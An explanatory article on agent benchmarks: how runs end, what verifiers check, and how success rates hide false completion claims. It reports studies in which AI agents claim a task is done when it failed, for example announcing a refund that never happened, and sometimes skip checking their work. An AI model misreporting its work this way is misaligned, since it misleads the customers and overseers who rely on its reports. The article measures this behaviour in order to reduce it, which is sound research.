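# Agent benchmarks that end when the agent stops, and the false completion claims they hide

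## How does an agent's run on a benchmark end, and what is scored?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads the current state of a screen, a terminal or a conversation, chooses an action and sees the result. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic way of checking the outcome. On many benchmarks, the agent decides when it has finished, and the published result is the share of runs that passed the check. A failed run therefore gets the same score whether the agent reported success or admitted failure.

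Agent benchmarks share four parts. The *task* is an instruction plus a starting situation. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, such as a copy of a website, a virtual computer or a database. The *harness* is the software that runs the model as an agent. It passes the model's actions to the environment, returns the results, and enforces limits on steps, time, money or tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The *verifier* checks the final state or a finished piece of work to determine whether the agent did the task.

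### One refund, four endings

Suppose an online shop tests a customer-service agent. A customer has returned a kettle and wants her €38 back. The environment is a copy of the shop's order database, with tools for finding orders and issuing refunds, and the harness allows 30 steps. After the run, the verifier checks the database and passes the run if the order's status is "refunded", the amount is right and no other order has changed. Real checks are similar. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) uses an order status of "refunded" to explain the database check in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

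If all goes well, the agent finds the order, calls the refund tool, reads the confirmation and issues a *stop action*, which is any action by which the agent itself ends the run. Depending on the benchmark, this action may be called stop, done, submit, finish or task_complete. The agent includes a message saying that the refund has gone through. This message is a *completion claim*, an explicit statement in a status field or final message that the task is done. The database matches the claim, and the run passes.

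Now suppose the refund tool returns an error because this refund needs a manager's approval. The agent overlooks the error, stops, and writes that the €38 is on its way. The order still has the status "returned", so the verifier fails the run, and the message is a *false completion claim*. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success" and illustrates it with an airline agent that announces a $686 refund that isn't in the database. Such a claim does harm because the customer thinks the matter is settled and does not ask again.

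After the same error, the agent could instead stop and write that it could not issue the refund and that a manager has to approve it. This run would also fail, because no money has moved, but the message would be an *honest failure report*, and the customer would know whom to contact.

The agent may also never reach the refund tool. It pages through the wrong customer's orders until the harness shuts the run down at step 30, before the agent has claimed anything. A run has a *limit ending* when the harness stops it because steps, time, tokens or money ran out.

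The four runs score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The *verified success rate* is the share of all runs that the verifier passes, so it can't distinguish between the three runs that scored 0. Finer scoring doesn't help much. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, gives partial credit over an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which shows how far the agent got but not what it said about its work.

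Verifiers also make mistakes, which can make a true claim look false. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that some were not failures. In one, the agent correctly listed the book recommendations the task asked for, but the verifier rejected the answer. A "false completion claim" is therefore a claim that is false according to the verifier.

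### Who ends the run?

The agent can usually end the run itself. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets 369 tasks on virtual computers and has the agent stop with DONE if it decides the task is finished, or FAIL if it decides the task is infeasible. The benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can tell which is the case. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) puts agents on working copies of websites and gives them a single stop action, which can include a written answer. An agent that believes the task is impossible is supposed to answer "N/A".

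Both benchmarks include some impossible tasks, for which FAIL or "N/A" is the correct response and earns full marks. An agent that stops may therefore be correctly reporting that a task can't be done, rather than claiming to have completed it. You can tell what the agent claimed only from which stop action it used and what it wrote.

If an agent doesn't stop on its own, the harness ends the run. In the original WebArena experiments, the harness did this after 30 state transitions, or earlier if the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same page or produced three invalid actions in a row. Limits have grown a lot since then. *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents on long workflows across several platforms, allows 300 steps for a task on one platform and up to 650 for a workflow that spans devices.

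In other benchmarks, the environment ends the run as soon as the goal is reached. In *RestoreBench* (2026), an agent tries to repair a power-grid model whose equations no longer converge on a solution. A successful repair ends the run with the status SUCCESS. Otherwise the run ends after ten manoeuvres or 2,400 seconds. The agent therefore can't end the run with a false claim, but the result also doesn't show whether the agent would have known that it was finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten earlier benchmarks for embodied agents, which move through simulated spaces. Four had a stop action, while in the other six only the evaluator ended the run.

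In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a second language model plays the customer and ends the conversation by writing one of three markers, for a finished request, a transfer or a request out of scope. The simulated customer can end the conversation too soon. Suppose the agent asks whether it should send the €38 to the original card, and the customer replies "yes, please" and puts the end marker in the same message. The run ends before the agent can call the refund tool, so it fails, though the agent neither claimed anything nor ran out of steps. To deal with such early exits, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) added instructions telling the simulated customer that giving consent does not complete the task and that it should wait until the agent has reported the actual outcome.

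Some benchmarks let whoever runs them decide how a run ends. SWE-bench asks models to fix real issues from GitHub, the code-hosting site, and runs each repository's tests on the resulting patch, according to *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026). The patch doesn't show how the run ended. That depends on the harness, and two teams can use different ones. A run can also have a *fixed budget*, which means the agent works for a set number of steps or hours and cannot stop early.

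### When does the verifier look, and does the limit matter?

Most verifiers check the result once, after the run ends. Epoch AI, a research group, explains in its review of OSWorld that the evaluation ignores intermediate steps, so an agent isn't penalized for reaching the target state in an unexpected way. In *OpenComputer* (2026), another benchmark of desktop tasks, the harness tries to save the open file before the checks run, in applications where that matters, so an agent that edited a document correctly but forgot to save it can still pass.

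WebArena checks either the written answer or the state of the site. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) summarizes this as matching the reference answer or validating the final state, but the check Zhou and colleagues defined can also examine earlier states.

Checking throughout the run takes more work and catches different things. *γ-Scape* (2026), a simulated world for mobile embodied agents, measures success after each action and by default ends the run after a set number of consecutive successful checks. BABA-Bench, in which agents help patients get care, checks each action for permission and evidence as the agent takes it. A run can reach all the right outcomes and still fail if, for instance, the agent sent a patient's records to a clinic without asking the patient. A harness can also check when the agent stops and reject the stop so that the run continues, which is called a *refused stop*.

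The remaining case is a run that reaches the step limit with the environment in a correct state. Suppose the agent in the shop issues the refund at step 28, then spends its last two steps rereading the order to check, and the harness cuts it off before it can stop. The customer has her money, but did the agent succeed?

In OSWorld, an agent can succeed on a feasible task without declaring DONE, because the reward depends on the state at the final step. In VIGIL, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built for embodied agents, a run that ends without the agent's report fails, whatever the state of the world. Each rule suits its benchmark's purpose, since OSWorld was designed to test whether the work gets done and VIGIL to test whether the agent can recognise that it is done. But an agent that has finished the work and is still double-checking it when the run ends can pass under OSWorld's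 rule and fail under VIGIL's.

*Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), a report on an AI research system, describes a run that got a perfect score despite stopping at its limit of 40 steps. The system had completed the research and was still going through rounds of its own verification. Another run in the same report hit its limit with two required items unmet, so "step limit reached" can describe both finished and unfinished work.

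As a compromise, BABA-Bench stops all case work after 150 actions but still lets the agent make a final statement. After the limit, the agent may use its finish tool once to submit a report that links each claim to evidence.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), an evaluation of web agents, goes further than any of these. Some models repeatedly found the right item but failed to make the final commit. Its "safe pass" rule counts such a run as a success if the agent had reached the right place and knew enough to act. In the shop, this would pass an agent that opened the right order but never pressed the refund button. If that agent also said it had issued the refund, the run would still pass, even though the database showed no refund.

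The table sets six benchmarks side by side.

| Benchmark | What ends a run | When the verifier checks | Can a run cut off at the limit pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Xie and colleagues | Agent (DONE or FAIL) or step limit | Once, on the final state | Yes, except on impossible tasks, which need FAIL |
| WebArena, Zhou and colleagues | Agent (stop), step limit, or repeated or invalid actions | After the run, on the answer or the site's state | Yes if graded on state; no if the task needs an answer |
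| τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues | Simulated user, with an end marker | On the final state; for some tasks also on messages and actions | The paper's list of success criteria has no entry for this |
| *γ-Scape* | Evaluator on success, agent's stop, or time or action limit | After each action | Only if success qualifies at that same moment |
| VIGIL, Chen and colleagues | Agent (report), step limit or invalid-action limit | At the end, on the state and the report | No |
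| BABA-Bench, Vasudevan and colleagues | Agent (finish) or 150 actions, then one last finish | At each action, plus outcomes | Yes; no pass condition requires finish |

When a WebArena run reaches its limit, the script that runs the benchmark writes a stop action for the agent, with "Early stop" and the reason as its text. The run then goes to the verifier like any other. A task graded on the state of a site can still pass, but if the task is a question, the verifier receives only that notice as the answer. Anyone who counts stop actions in the logs must also read their text to exclude the ones the script wrote.

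### Terminated or truncated

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has a standard distinction that partly covers how a run ends. An episode (one run) is *terminated* if it reaches an end that belongs to the task, such as a robot putting a cup on the shelf or breaking it. It is *truncated* if something outside the task, usually a time limit, cuts it off.

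Whether an episode terminated or ran out of time affects how a program should learn from it. A common method estimates the value V(s) of each state s, which is the reward the program can expect from there on. After an action that brings reward r and leads to a new state s′, the method moves its estimate for the old state towards r + γV(s′), where γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1. If the episode terminated, the target is r alone, because no further reward can follow. If it ran out of time, the target should keep γV(s′), because the task could have continued. A program that treats a timeout as termination will learn that an unfinished refund at step 30 is worthless, even though one more click would have completed it.

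For that reason, simulators often return two separate flags, which evaluation code tends to merge. In Stanford's published code for BEHAVIOR, its household-robot benchmark, either flag adds one to the trial count, and a separate success field determines whether to add one to the success count. The final tally doesn't record which flag was set. WebArena's script reads the first flag, discards the second and counts the steps itself. OSWorld's environment sets the same "done" flag whether the agent chooses DONE or FAIL, and records the choice in a separate field.

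The easiest way to improve the shop's results would be to keep the truncation flag next to the score. The flag would identify the agent that ran out of steps, but it wouldn't distinguish the agent that invented a refund from the one that asked for a manager, since both of those runs terminated and failed. Telling those two apart requires a record of what each agent claimed. AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, can store such a record. According to Advani, the agent's last call can write a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, while separate tests check what changed. Even there, some runs end with no status, and two of the agent designs that Advani examined write "success" whenever they finish, regardless of what happened before.

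## Why were agents given a stop action?

Benchmarks for robot navigation had a stop action years before language models began to operate browsers and terminals. In these benchmarks, a simulated robot sees the inside of a building through a camera and has to reach a place or an object. Researchers had the robot choose when to stop because they wanted to test whether it could tell that it had reached the right place.

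Around 2017, some researchers let the simulator end the run once the robot came close enough to the goal, much as RestoreBench does after a successful repair. Suppose a robot has to find the kitchen and wanders through the house at random. If it happens to enter the kitchen, the simulator ends the run and records a success. In a real house, nothing would stop the robot, and it would wander out again.

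In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018), Anderson, Chang and colleagues advised against this rule on behalf of a working group of navigation researchers. They recommended giving the agent a special action, such as DONE, to signal that it has finished. The evaluator should check the agent's position at that moment, "not at some favorable preceding time during the episode". If the agent never signals, the run fails, even if it came close to the goal. They wanted the signal because an agent can stumble on the goal without understanding that it has arrived.

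*Bayesian Relational Memory for Semantic Visual Navigation* (2019) shows how much requiring a stop action can change success rates. Simulated agents had up to 1,000 steps to find a type of room, such as a kitchen or a garage, in unfamiliar houses. When the simulator detected success automatically, an agent that moved at random succeeded in 13.0% of tasks and the best agent in 41.1%. When the agents had to stop in the right room themselves, these rates fell to 1.8% and 17.3%. The random agent's success rate therefore dropped from about a third of the best agent's to about a tenth.

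The best agent also lost more than half its successes. In this experiment, an image classifier decided when to stop, so if it mistook a dining room for a kitchen, it ended a run that might have reached the kitchen later. Agents in *Visual Semantic Navigation using Scene Priors* (2018) also did better without a stop action.

Another working group applied the idea to searching for objects, with tasks such as "find a chair". In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) set four conditions for success. The first, which they called intentionality, is the only one that concerns the agent's judgement. The agent must issue a STOP action to indicate that it "believes" it has reached the object. The other three concern where the agent is. It must be in a spot where a robot of its size can stand, it must be close to the object (they suggested within 1 m), and the object must be in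 view or visible if the agent turned its camera.

### Oracle success

A robot that fails under these rules may have got lost, or it may have reached the goal and not stopped there. Researchers already had a way to tell these failures apart. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) had introduced Room-to-Room, a benchmark in which an agent follows written directions through scans of real buildings. One set of directions leads upstairs, past a piano and through an archway, to some moose antlers on a wall, where the agent should wait. The agent succeeds if it chooses to stop within 3 m of the goal. The paper also gives each agent's success under an "oracle" stopping rule, which treats the agent as if it had stopped at the point on its path closest to the goal. Misra and colleagues had used the same evaluation in 2017.

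Let d_t be the walking distance to the goal after step t, and let T be the last step of the run. The run is a success if the agent stops and d_T is below 3 m. It is an *oracle success* if any of d_0, …, d_T is below 3 m. Every success is also an oracle success, so the oracle success rate minus the success rate is the share of runs that came within 3 m of the goal and still failed.

In the original experiments, the best trained agent had a success rate of 38.6% and an oracle success rate of 52.9% in buildings it had seen during training, so in about one run in seven it reached the goal but didn't stop there. In unfamiliar test buildings, the two rates were 20.4% and 26.6%. People who followed the same kind of directions scored 86.4% and 90.2%, so they sometimes walked past the goal too.

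Agents have improved a lot since then. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 100 tasks from R2R-CE, a version of Room-to-Room in which the robot moves in small steps instead of jumping between fixed points. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 82.3% success and 84.7% oracle success.

One of its failed runs illustrates the gap. The agent correctly left a bedroom, crossed a small red room and entered a white stair hall, where it came within 3 m of the goal. Then it crossed the hall to the doorway of another red room and stopped, 3.62 m from the goal. This run is a failure but an oracle success, because the agent would have passed if it had stopped in the stair hall.

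Zhao, Qi and Wu (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, found a gap of 7 to 9 points between success and oracle success on Room-to-Room for four leading methods. They tried to close it with a separate model that looked back over each finished path and picked the spot that best matched the directions. Even with the whole path available, the model closed only a third of the gap for one method, DUET, raising success from 72% to 75% when oracle success was 81%.

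A large gap between success and oracle success doesn't always mean the agent stops badly, because wandering also raises oracle success. A robot that visits every room will always pass the goal. In *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested an agent that explored many candidate routes before choosing one. Its success rate was 61%. Its oracle success was 70% counting only the chosen route, but 97% counting every point it had explored. The gap grew from 9 points to 36, although the agent's final choices were no worse.

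### Two mistakes, one zero

The 2018 working group added DONE to test the agent's judgement, but the main score it recommended doesn't report that judgement separately. The score is SPL, or success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal in run i, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Sᵢ is 1 if the agent signalled DONE close enough to the goal, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.5.

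An agent that signals DONE in the wrong room gets an Sᵢ of 0, and so does one that stands next to the goal but never signals. The average therefore doesn't distinguish a false claim of arrival from the opposite mistake, failing to recognise arrival.

Batra and colleagues noticed part of this problem. Under the heading "All failures are not equal", they pointed out that an agent that travels 30 m and stops just outside the permitted radius gets the same score as one that never moves. Their complaint was about partial progress rather than what the agent had declared, and they left the design of a better measure to others.

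Later benchmarks such as VIGIL score the agent's report separately, but even a small table can distinguish wrong stops from runs that reach the step limit. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026) includes such a table for 50 navigation runs. Of the 24 failures, three ended with a stop outside the 3 m radius and 21 ended at the limit of 100 steps. The software around the model could reject a stop, so the model may have wrongly declared arrival more often than those three failures show.

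The same table shows that the agent stopped near the goal in 18 runs and happened to be near it when its steps ran out in eight more. In one of those eight, it was 0.68 m away and still issuing commands to move forward. Dai and colleagues counted all 26 as successes, a success rate of 52%. Under the 2018 rule, which requires the signal, the rate would be 36%.

### What the gap recovers and what it misses

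The gap between oracle success and success recovers some of the lost information, because it counts the runs in which the agent reached the goal and then stopped too late or not at all. It leaves out runs in which the agent stopped too early, since a run that never reached the goal fails on both measures.

Early stops can be much more common than late ones. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) tested a small navigation model on 1,839 R2R-CE tasks and reported how its runs ended. The table gives averages over three separately trained versions.

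| How the run ended | Share of runs | Success? | Oracle success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped within 3 m of the goal | 53.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Came within 3 m, then stopped elsewhere | 8.5% | No | Yes |
| Stopped without ever coming within 3 m | 34.0% | No | No |
| Never stopped | 4.2% | No | In about a tenth of these runs |

The gap here is 8.9 points, and nearly all of it is late stops. In four times as many runs, the agent stopped without ever having been near the goal, and the gap does not include those runs.

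This model stops only when its estimated probability of being near the goal exceeds 0.9. The estimate averaged 0.955 when the model stopped, but only 45.4% of stops were within 2 m of the goal, the distance that counted as near in its training.

Karim and colleagues also measured how much success would rise with better stopping. They ignored one trained version's own stops and ended each run once the robot was within 1.5 m of the goal. Success rose 18.9 points, from 53.6% to 72.5%. The gap for this version was only 8.6 points, so more than half of the improvement must have come from runs that had originally stopped too early.

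Language models add a further complication, because an agent may stop without concluding that it has arrived. In *Learning to Terminate in Object Navigation* (2023), the action Done both declares success and ends the run. Many navigation benchmarks give an agent no way to give up without declaring success. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents actions for moving, turning and stopping, with no equivalent of OSWorld's FAIL.

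In one set of 100 runs examined in detail, Opus 5.5 failed 18 tasks and ended all 18 of those runs with STOP. Only one of the 18 closing messages claimed success. In 15, the agent wrote that it couldn't confirm it had arrived, and in two it wrote that it hadn't reached the goal. Treating every STOP as a claim of arrival would therefore count 18 false claims instead of one.

Five of the 18 runs had come within 3 m of the goal, so they make up the gap. One was the run through the stair hall. In another, the agent followed a red carpet through six rooms, wrote along the way that it might have gone too far, kept going and stopped 34 m from the goal. A separate instance of Opus 5.5 reviewed the logs and attributed the stair-hall failure mainly to a bad decision about where to stop, and the other four mainly to a wrong turn or an aimless search. No human independently checked that review.

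The gap also leaves out a run that stopped 3.03 m from the goal, 3 cm too far away, and the only false completion claim of the 18. The agent that made that claim stopped on the wrong side of a sofa, 3.99 m from the goal, and never came within 3 m.

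## What does a verified success rate leave undetermined?

Suppose an agent has a verified success rate of 40%. The other 60% of its runs failed, and any number of those failures, from none to all of them, may have ended with a false completion claim. Let SR be the success rate and F the share of all runs that fail and carry a completion claim. Every run counted in F is a failure, so

0 ≤ F ≤ 1 − SR

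At a given success rate (SR), the share of all runs in which the agent falsely claims success (F) can be anywhere from 0, if the agent admits every failure, to 1 − SR, if it always claims success. This range is widest on hard benchmarks. F could be as high as 80% when the success rate is 20%, but can't exceed 5% when it is 95%.

A log that also records how each run ended can lower the upper bound. A limit ending normally contains no completion claim. Let E be the share of all runs that the agent ended itself and that failed. Then

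0 ≤ F ≤ E

Some benchmarks already record why a run ended. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which examines whether the model or the harness causes failures, counts a run on the benchmark VitaBench as ending normally only if its termination reason is "agent_stop". E is still only an upper bound, because an agent can also stop to report that it failed. The bound doesn't hold for BABA-Bench, where an agent can still make a claim after reaching the limit.

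If the log records the agent's completion claims, F is the number of failed runs that contain one, but the verifier may have failed some of those runs wrongly. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) independently grades the run again and compares the agent's claim with the new grade, which separates false claims from grading errors.

### Two agents with the same score

Agent X and Agent Y each attempt 200 tasks and succeed at 80. The table shows what happened in each agent's other 120 runs and what a reader could work out about F from each kind of log.

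| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Verified successes | 80 | 80 |
| False completion claims | 110 | 10 |
| Honest failure reports | 0 | 70 |
| Limit endings | 10 | 40 |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% |
| F, from the success rate alone | 0 to 60% | 0 to 60% |
| F, if the log shows who ended each run | 0 to 55% | 0 to 40% |
| F, if the log holds the claims | 55% | 5% |

If each task were a refund request, Agent X would leave 110 customers waiting for money that isn't coming and Agent Y would leave 10, but a leaderboard would show the two agents tied.

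Recording who ended each run lowers Agent X's upper bound to 55%, its true figure, but lowers Agent Y's only to 40%, eight times its true figure. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so a reader still couldn't tell which agent makes more false claims.

### A share of what?

Even when an agent's claims are known, the rate of false claims depends on the denominator. Agent X's 110 false claims are 55% of its runs and 92% of its failures. If it also claimed success in all 80 runs that passed, they are 58% of its success claims. The corresponding figures for Agent Y, under the same assumption, are 5%, 8% and 11%. A paper that gives a "false claim rate" without naming the denominator could be reporting any of these.

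The three figures are linked:

F = (share of runs with a claim) × (share of claims that are false)

F = (1 − SR) × (share of failures with a claim)

Which one matters depends on who is asking. The shop's owner, who wants to know how many customers will get a wrong message, needs the share of all runs that end in a false claim. A customer who has just read that her refund has gone through needs the share of completion claims that are false. A developer who wants to know how the agent behaves when it fails needs the share of failures that it reports as successes. This last share is also the fairest of the three for comparing agents of different ability, because F tends to fall as an agent gets better at the tasks, even if the agent never admits a failure.

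*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports enough to calculate all three rates. Agents control robot arms in 30 tasks, and they can declare completion, give up or reach a limit. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, declared completion in 94.6% of runs, and 26.0% of those claims were false. Multiplying these figures gives F, the share of all runs that ended in a false claim, as 24.6%. Of its failed runs, 82.1% ended with a claim of completion. For Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the corresponding figures were 91.8%, 21.8% and 70.9%, so F was about 20%. It would be accurate to say that Claude Code made a false claim in about a quarter of its runs, or in about four fifths of its failures.

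The choice can even change which agent looks better. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, tested agents that write code to control a simulated two-armed robot. An agent ends its run by calling "done", with a field for whether it believes it succeeded. Each combination of model and harness made 75 attempts, and the published counts give these shares:

| Model and harness | False claims | Share of runs | Share of failures | Share of success claims |
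|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 3 | 4.0% | 15.0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 13 | 17.3% | 34.2% | 26.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 11 | 14.7% | 26.8% | 26.8% |

GPT-6 Astra does best on every measure. But Opus 5 has a lower rate of false success claims in Claude Code than in the reference harness when measured as a share of runs or failures, and a very slightly higher rate as a share of claims. Much of the difference arises because more of its failed runs in Claude Code hit a limit before the agent had made any claim (18 of 41, compared with 11 of 38 in the reference harness). Excluding those runs, Opus 5 claimed success in 11 of 23 failures in Claude Code and 13 of 27 in the reference harness, which is 48% in both.

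Claude Sonnet 5 is a more extreme case. It left 70 of its 75 attempts without an explicit claim, 69 of them because it ran into a limit. Its F therefore can't be higher than 5 in 75, or 6.7%, well below that of Opus 5. This is weak evidence about its honesty because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, a forced ending leaves the agent's final judgement unobserved.

Advani excluded 3,120 runs with no recorded status, so the 75.8% rate of false success on AppWorld covers only failures in which the agent had recorded either success or failure (1,425 of 1,879). Calculated this way, Agent X's rate would be 100% and Agent Y's 12.5%.

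Question-answering research has the same problem with the term "hallucination rate". *MedMemoryBench* (2026) defines it as the share of incorrect responses in which the model gave an unsupported answer instead of declining, which corresponds to a share of failures. One of the two rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides by all responses except abstentions, which corresponds to a share of claims. A model that declines most questions it can't answer could score low on the first definition and high on the second if the few answers it attempts are mostly wrong.

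When several judges review each run, the rule for combining their verdicts also matters. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scientists' requests, had three judges look for overclaiming, which means reporting more than was done and is broader than false completion claims. The share of runs counted as overclaiming was 54.4% if one judge's finding was enough, 26.9% if at least two judges had to find it, and 12.9% if all three did. The judges found overclaiming in 31.4% of their individual assessments, which is the average of those three rates.

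### When does it pay to claim success?

A scoring rule also affects what an agent has reason to report. Suppose an agent is about to stop, and its work has probability p of being right. If the verifier checks only the final state, the agent's expected score is p whatever it writes. In some benchmarks, admitting failure scores 0, as FAIL does on a feasible OSWorld task, while claiming success still has an expected score of p. Under either rule, claiming success never lowers the agent's expected score, even if p is 1%.

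Now suppose a correct claim scores 1, a false claim scores −λ and an admission scores 0. The expected score from claiming success is

p − λ(1 − p)

Claiming success has an expected score above zero only if p > λ/(1 + λ), where p is the probability that the claim is right and λ is the penalty for a false claim. With λ = 1, the agent should claim success only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 4, the threshold is 80%. An agent that is 70% sure would expect a claim to score 0.4 points with λ = 1 and −0.5 with λ = 4, so with λ = 4 it should admit that it may have failed.

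For a penalty on false completion claims to work, an admission of failure has to score zero even if the work is correct. Otherwise, an agent could report failure every time, collect the points for its successful runs and never be penalized.

These penalties would give the two agents in the example different scores. With λ = 1, Agent X scores 80 − 110 = −30 and Agent Y scores 80 − 10 = 70. With λ = 4, they score −360 and 40. An agent that immediately gave up on all 200 tasks would score 0, which is higher than Agent X's score under either penalty.

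A penalty for false claims also gives the agent a reason to check its work. Suppose a check would show for certain whether the refund went through, but the agent couldn't fix the problem if it didn't. If only success is scored, checking can't raise the agent's score, because it doesn't change whether the refund went through. With λ = 4 and p = 0.7, the agent's best option without checking is to admit failure and score 0. If it checks, it can claim success when the refund went through and admit failure when it didn't, for an average score of 0.7.

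Agents often skip such checks. On 23 of their robot tasks, Bai and colleagues found that Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims, and Codex 92.1% of its false claims, without looking at the scene again. Another look was often unnecessary. A fresh model shown only the final images the agent had received recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

### The comparison with exams

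Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument about models that answer questions. They compare a language model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A blank scores zero and a guess might be right, so the student should always guess. They prove that under this kind of grading "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure.

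"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, a benchmark of software fixes, where a wrong patch and an admission of uncertainty both score zero.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of this research for general readers, compares two real models that resemble Agents X and Y. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

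Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself. They would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This formula inverts the one for the threshold above, so t = 0.8 gives a penalty of 4. (For t = 0.75 their paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) At least one current index, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), already has a fixed penalty. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an incorrect answer, which puts the threshold at 50%.

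The argument doesn't fully apply to some agent benchmarks, because its proof assumes that an admission scores zero. That is true of exam questions, but if a benchmark's verifier checks only the database, an honest message doesn't lower the agent's score. Such a benchmark fails to reward honesty, which is a weaker fault than penalizing it.

A benchmark score also shapes an agent only if developers train on it or use it to decide which version to keep. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that scores are "effectively optimized throughout LLM development", including in the choice of data and algorithms. This is plausible, but they don't measure how strong the effect is.

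There is better evidence that penalties work when developers do train on them. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained small models with the same three rewards as above: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. On competition mathematics, increasing λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised the share of declined questions from almost none to 34%. Too high a penalty can make a model useless. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained with λ = 20 declined every question.

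Telling a model about the penalty seems to do less, though the evidence is mixed. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for an error, and the models typically still declined less than 1% of questions. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four other leading models, which did decline more often as the stated penalty rose. But with a penalty of 3 or 9, all four still declined too rarely and scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. Both experiments used questions with short answers, so they don't show how a penalty would affect an agent's report on an hour of work.

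Some developers also look at false claims of success. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. If the companies act on those results, they put some pressure on agents not to overclaim, even while public leaderboards rank by success alone.

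### What if someone checks everything anyway?

The success rate is arguably still the right measure when someone will check every output. If a programmer runs a complete set of tests on each patch before using it, a false claim does no harm beyond the failure itself, so what matters is how many patches pass. In the formula, λ and the threshold are then both 0, so the agent should always submit its best attempt.

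This is a good reply, and the researchers who favour penalties largely accept it. Kalai and colleagues treat ordinary accuracy as the case with zero penalty, and say the right penalty depends on the situation, because a made-up acronym matters less than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. Mohamadi and colleagues use λ to represent the effort of checking as well as the harm from errors, and note that a check can take milliseconds for a trivia question or hours for a formal proof.

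So the reply holds when checks are reliable and take little effort. When they take a lot of effort, people will want to use the agent's own report to decide what to check, and the success rate doesn't show how many checks that will require. Someone who checks only the runs that Agent X says it completed has to check 190 runs to find 80 successes, or about 2.4 checks per success. For Agent Y, it is 90 runs, or about 1.1 checks per success.

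The reply also requires that whoever relies on the agent have something like the benchmark's verifier. A programmer with a good set of tests has one, but the customer waiting for her €38 can't look in the shop's database.

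## What appears when the final report is scored apart from the final state?

Agents X and Y are imaginary, but the VIGIL benchmark provides the same kinds of counts for real models. Chen and colleagues introduced it in May 2026. It gives agents household tasks in simulated homes and scores the agent's report separately from the state of the home. A run without a report always fails.

VIGIL has 1,000 episodes, each with one instruction, such as to open a fridge. At every step the agent receives a picture from its camera, and it keeps a text record of up to 20 earlier turns. It can move, tilt the camera, click on a point in the picture to act on the object there, or report. The agent isn't told whether an action worked, so it has to judge from later pictures. If it were told, it could report correctly just by repeating the simulator's confirmation.

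A run ends when the agent submits its report or reaches the limit on steps or invalid actions. The report has a status and a short justification, but only the status affects the score. An agent should choose "success" if it has done the task and can choose "fail" if it can't do it.

The episodes fall into eight families of 125. Four test a single skill:

- clicking on a named object
- moving to within 1.5 m of a visible object
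- finding an object that is out of view
- reporting whether a visible object is on or off, or open or closed

The other four combine skills. The agent has to approach and operate an object, search for and operate one, carry out a sequence such as taking something from a cupboard and putting it elsewhere, or clear an obstacle first. The step limit ranges from 5 for the simplest tasks to 40 for the hardest.

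### Two scores and the gap between them

VIGIL gives each run two scores. W is 1 if the home is in the goal state when the run ends. B, VIGIL's measure of success, is 1 if W is 1 and the agent also ended the run with a matching report. The average of each score is the share of runs that met its condition.

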